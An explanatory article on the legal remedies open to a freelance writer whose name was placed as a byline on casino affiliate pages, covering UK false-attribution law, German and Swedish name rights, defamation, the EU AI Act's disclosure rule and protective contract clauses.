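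Some other freelancers have a clearer claim against a company outside the EU. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) describes complaints in four countries over Outlier, a platform where freelancers train AI systems. The privacy group noyb alleges that tracking code from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while the freelancers worked. Scale AI, the company behind Outlier, has no EU base, but tracking is a form of monitoring, which the GDPR covers even when it is done by a company outside the EU. Collecting a fine from such a company could still be difficult.

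Complaining to a regulator is free. The regulator can fine a company and order it to correct its pages, but it can't award compensation. It must report on progress or the outcome within three months, though an investigation may take far longer. A court can award compensation and order corrections. The GDPR lets a person sue where they live, and they can sue and complain to a regulator at the same time.

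Going to court is expensive for both sides. In June 2026 a court dismissed the historian Laurence Westgaph's data protection claim against Mill Media, a British news publisher, but the company was still left with £75,000 in costs (Brooker, 2026, *Court sets precedent on source protection in Westgaph-Mill Media case*). A freelancer with a modest claim for distress could easily spend more on lawyers than he could win.

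Touati would also need an enforceable judgment. EU rules would make a Swedish judgment fairly easy to enforce in Malta. A 2019 treaty on civil judgments has applied between the EU and Britain since July 2025, but it excludes defamation, privacy and intellectual property, and most claims about a byline probably fall into those categories. Suing Finixio in England might therefore be safer, even though Touati lives in Stockholm.

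He first needs to know which company to sue. EU law requires commercial websites to give the name and address of the business that runs them. The published reports don't say what details the German Esports Insider site gave.

### False attribution in British copyright law

Section 84 of Britain's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* gives people the right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them as author. *Moral rights a non event again*, an article by the law firm Osborne Clarke, explains that this right belongs to the person named on the text, not to whoever wrote it.

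Touati would have to prove that the page was a literary work, that it named him as the author and that he didn't write it. A byline is an obvious statement of authorship. His main evidence that he didn't write the casino pages is his own word.

A publisher that issues printed copies to the public can be liable for a false byline even if it honestly believed the byline was correct. Publishing a text online generally counts as communicating it to the public, and the claimant then has to show that the publisher knew, or had reason to believe, that the attribution was false.

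If a program added Touati's name to the May articles by default, Clickout could say it hadn't noticed, although it knew he had left. That defence would be much weaker for the casino pages, which came back online after his complaint gave the company reason to check.

A writer can probably still bring a claim under section 84 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* if AI wrote the text. The Act's rights to receive credit and to object to damaging changes apply only to copyright works and exclude computer-generated ones. Section 84 has neither limit. A publisher could still argue that a text with no human author isn't a "literary work", but the Act defines the term broadly enough to cover almost anything written down.

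Section 84 also has no exception for the press, whereas the other two rights do not apply to articles written for a newspaper, magazine or similar periodical. That exception would be a problem for a British writer in the position of Chris Button, the former GamesHub contributor whose old articles had links to casino guides added to them. The right to object to damaging changes covers additions to a text, but a games site could argue that it is a "similar periodical" and therefore exempt.

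The best-known case on section 84 is *Clark v Associated Newspapers*. In 1997 London's Evening Standard ran a weekly parody of the Conservative politician Alan Clark's diaries, which had sold well. Each column carried Clark's photograph and a heading such as "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary". Underneath, the paper named the real writer, Peter Bradshaw, in capitals and explained that he was imagining Clark's thoughts.

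The judge still found in Clark's favour. According to *Law report* (O'Hanlon, 1998), the judge thought the newspaper had "succeeded too well" in making the columns look real, so that a substantial number of readers took Clark for the author. He barred the newspaper from publishing parodies in that format but said it could continue if it made Bradshaw's authorship clear enough.

Touati's case is simpler in one respect, because a page bylined only to him would give readers no sign that somebody else wrote it. This could matter because section 84 requires the court to settle on a single meaning for the attribution, according to a case note on *Alan Kenneth McKenzie Clark v Associated Newspapers Ltd*. Clark's second claim, passing off, did not require a single meaning. Passing off protects a business or professional reputation against misrepresentation, so it was enough that many readers would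 be misled.

Touati would find it harder than Clark did to prove passing off. Clark was a famous diarist with books on sale in Britain, whereas Touati would have to show that British readers recognised his name and that the false byline was likely to damage his reputation with them.

The German pages are also harder to claim over because section 84 protects against publication to the British public. A German casino guide is aimed at people elsewhere, even if someone in London can open it. If the five May articles were in English on The Escapist, they would give him a stronger claim in Britain than the 28 casino pages.

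Even a good claim could be expensive to bring. The Independent reported that the Standard faced a legal bill of about £250,000 after losing to Clark, before the court had set damages.

### German and Swedish laws on names

Section 12 of the German Civil Code lets people stop others from using their name without permission if this harms a legitimate interest. German courts usually ask whether the use would confuse people about who is behind something. A byline that credits Touati with another person's text could meet that test, because it presents him as the author.

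He might do better with the general right of personality, which German courts derived from the constitution. It protects people from having words they never said attributed to them. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld damages for Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, over a published interview that never took place. A false byline attributes a whole article to someone, so the principle fits the casino pages well.

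Touati would not have to prove that anyone acted deliberately or carelessly to have his name removed and stop the publisher from using it again. To get money for the injury to his personality, he would have to show that the violation was serious. A court might not consider one guide to Google Pay casinos serious enough, but 28 such pages after a complaint would be harder to dismiss.

It might be difficult to get the case before a German court, though. If the operator is in Malta, EU rulings on online publication allow a person to seek removal only where the publisher is based or where the person has their centre of interests. Touati's centre of interests is presumably in Sweden. If the operator is British, Germany's own rules apply, and its courts have a good reason to accept a case about pages written in German for German readers. He would then have to get the judgment enforced in Britain.

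Sweden's 1978 law on names and pictures in advertising addresses commercial use more directly. It prohibits a business from using a person's name in marketing without consent, whether or not the person is famous. A business that breaks this rule owes the person reasonable payment, and further compensation if it acted deliberately or negligently.

The casino pages probably count as marketing, because they earn the publisher affiliate commission. Clickout could reply that the pages are editorial reviews and that Touati's name only identified their author. This defence is less convincing for a page of casino recommendations that someone else wrote, because an independent-looking byline can make an advert more persuasive. Territory is again the bigger difficulty, because a Swedish court might decide the law does not cover marketing aimed at Germans.

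### Defamation and malicious falsehood

Touati could also argue that the pages damaged his reputation. In England, a claimant must show that a statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. The usual time limit is one year from publication, so a claim over the five articles would have to start by late May 2027.

A false suggestion about someone's commercial work can be defamatory. In *Tolley v Fry* (1931), a chocolate company used a caricature of an amateur golfer in an advert without his permission. The House of Lords accepted that people could take this to mean he had taken money and compromised his amateur status.

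Touati's claim would be weaker, because writing about casinos is legal and he had openly done it before becoming a journalist. He would have a better argument if readers thought he had passed off AI text as his own, or if the pages directed people to casinos outside Germany's self-exclusion scheme. He would also have to show that enough people saw the pages and thought worse of him. 5RB, a barristers' chambers specialising in media law, describes a dismissed worker's claim that failed partly because the words had reached a small number of people at best.

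Malicious falsehood is a separate claim that doesn't require damage to reputation. The claimant must prove, among other things, that the words were false and that the defendant published them maliciously, according to the Supreme Court of Judicature's judgment in a case brought by the politician Rupert Allason. The claimant generally also has to show that the words caused financial loss or were likely to. Malice usually means that the publisher knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Repeating a false byline after a complaint could be evidence of malice, but an overlooked setting in the publishing software would suggest carelessness.

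### The EU's rule on disclosing AI text

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose when they publish certain AI-generated text. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, after the last reported update to the casino pages. A 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act offered more time for a different duty, which requires makers of AI systems to mark their output so that software can recognise it.

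The disclosure rule covers only text published to inform the public "on matters of public interest", a phrase the Act does not define. A news report on gambling addiction would surely qualify, and an investigation into which casinos refuse to pay winners might too. A ranking of casinos that accept Google Pay looks more like advertising or shopping advice, so it probably falls outside the rule. A regulator could still apply the rule if a page claimed to tell readers which casinos were safe or legal, since gambling harm is a public concern.

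Text is also exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. If Clickout's "human checks and edits" are genuine, they could meet the first condition. To meet the second, some company would have to take editorial responsibility for the German site. Clickout could do so without owning the site, but Touati could then more easily hold it responsible for his byline.

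The claim that people check the articles could also hurt Clickout in a false-attribution case. If an editor read a casino page in July and approved it with Touati's name at the top, the company would find it harder to argue that it had no reason to believe the byline was false. The company could not rely on the exception for human review if nobody read the page.

The AI Act would be of limited use to Touati anyway. Anyone can report a suspected breach to a national authority, but the disclosure rule doesn't compensate writers or require an accurate byline. A publisher could add a notice that AI had generated the text and still leave his name above it.

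### What a contract can add

A contract can protect a writer where the general law is unclear. Open Rights Group's *Moral rights* cites *Frisby v BBC*, in which a scriptwriter blocked changes to his work because his contract barred the BBC from making "structural" alterations. He did not have to prove that the changes damaged his reputation.

No report describes what Touati's contract said about his name, so it could help either side. British law lets writers consent to uses that would otherwise infringe section 84. They can also give up the right in a signed document, even for future works. A general permission to publish his own articles under his name shouldn't cover putting his name on other people's articles. A broad waiver of all "moral rights", the legal term for this group of authors' rights, could be a serious obstacle. The contract may also specify which country's law applies and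 which courts can hear a dispute.

Britain's National Union of Journalists advises freelances not to waive their moral rights. Under its code of conduct, journalists should not endorse commercial products in advertising, except for their own work or the outlet that employs them. The code does not bind Clickout, but it would help a writer explain to a court or an editor why a false byline on a casino page is damaging.

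The American union contracts that let McClatchy's reporters withhold their bylines are a useful model, but they mainly cover people who still work for the publisher. Freelancers also need protection after the work ends. A suitable clause would limit the use of a writer's name to text that they wrote or approved, and require the publisher to remove the name within a few days if anyone substantially changed that text. The clause would also remain in force after the contract ended and bind any company that later bought or ran the site.

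A fixed payment for each breach could spare the writer from proving exactly how much a false byline cost them, though courts can reject a sum that is out of proportion to the interest it protects. The clause should name the company that has to comply. Otherwise, a freelancer whose work moves between sites, as Touati's did, could be left not knowing who has to honour it.
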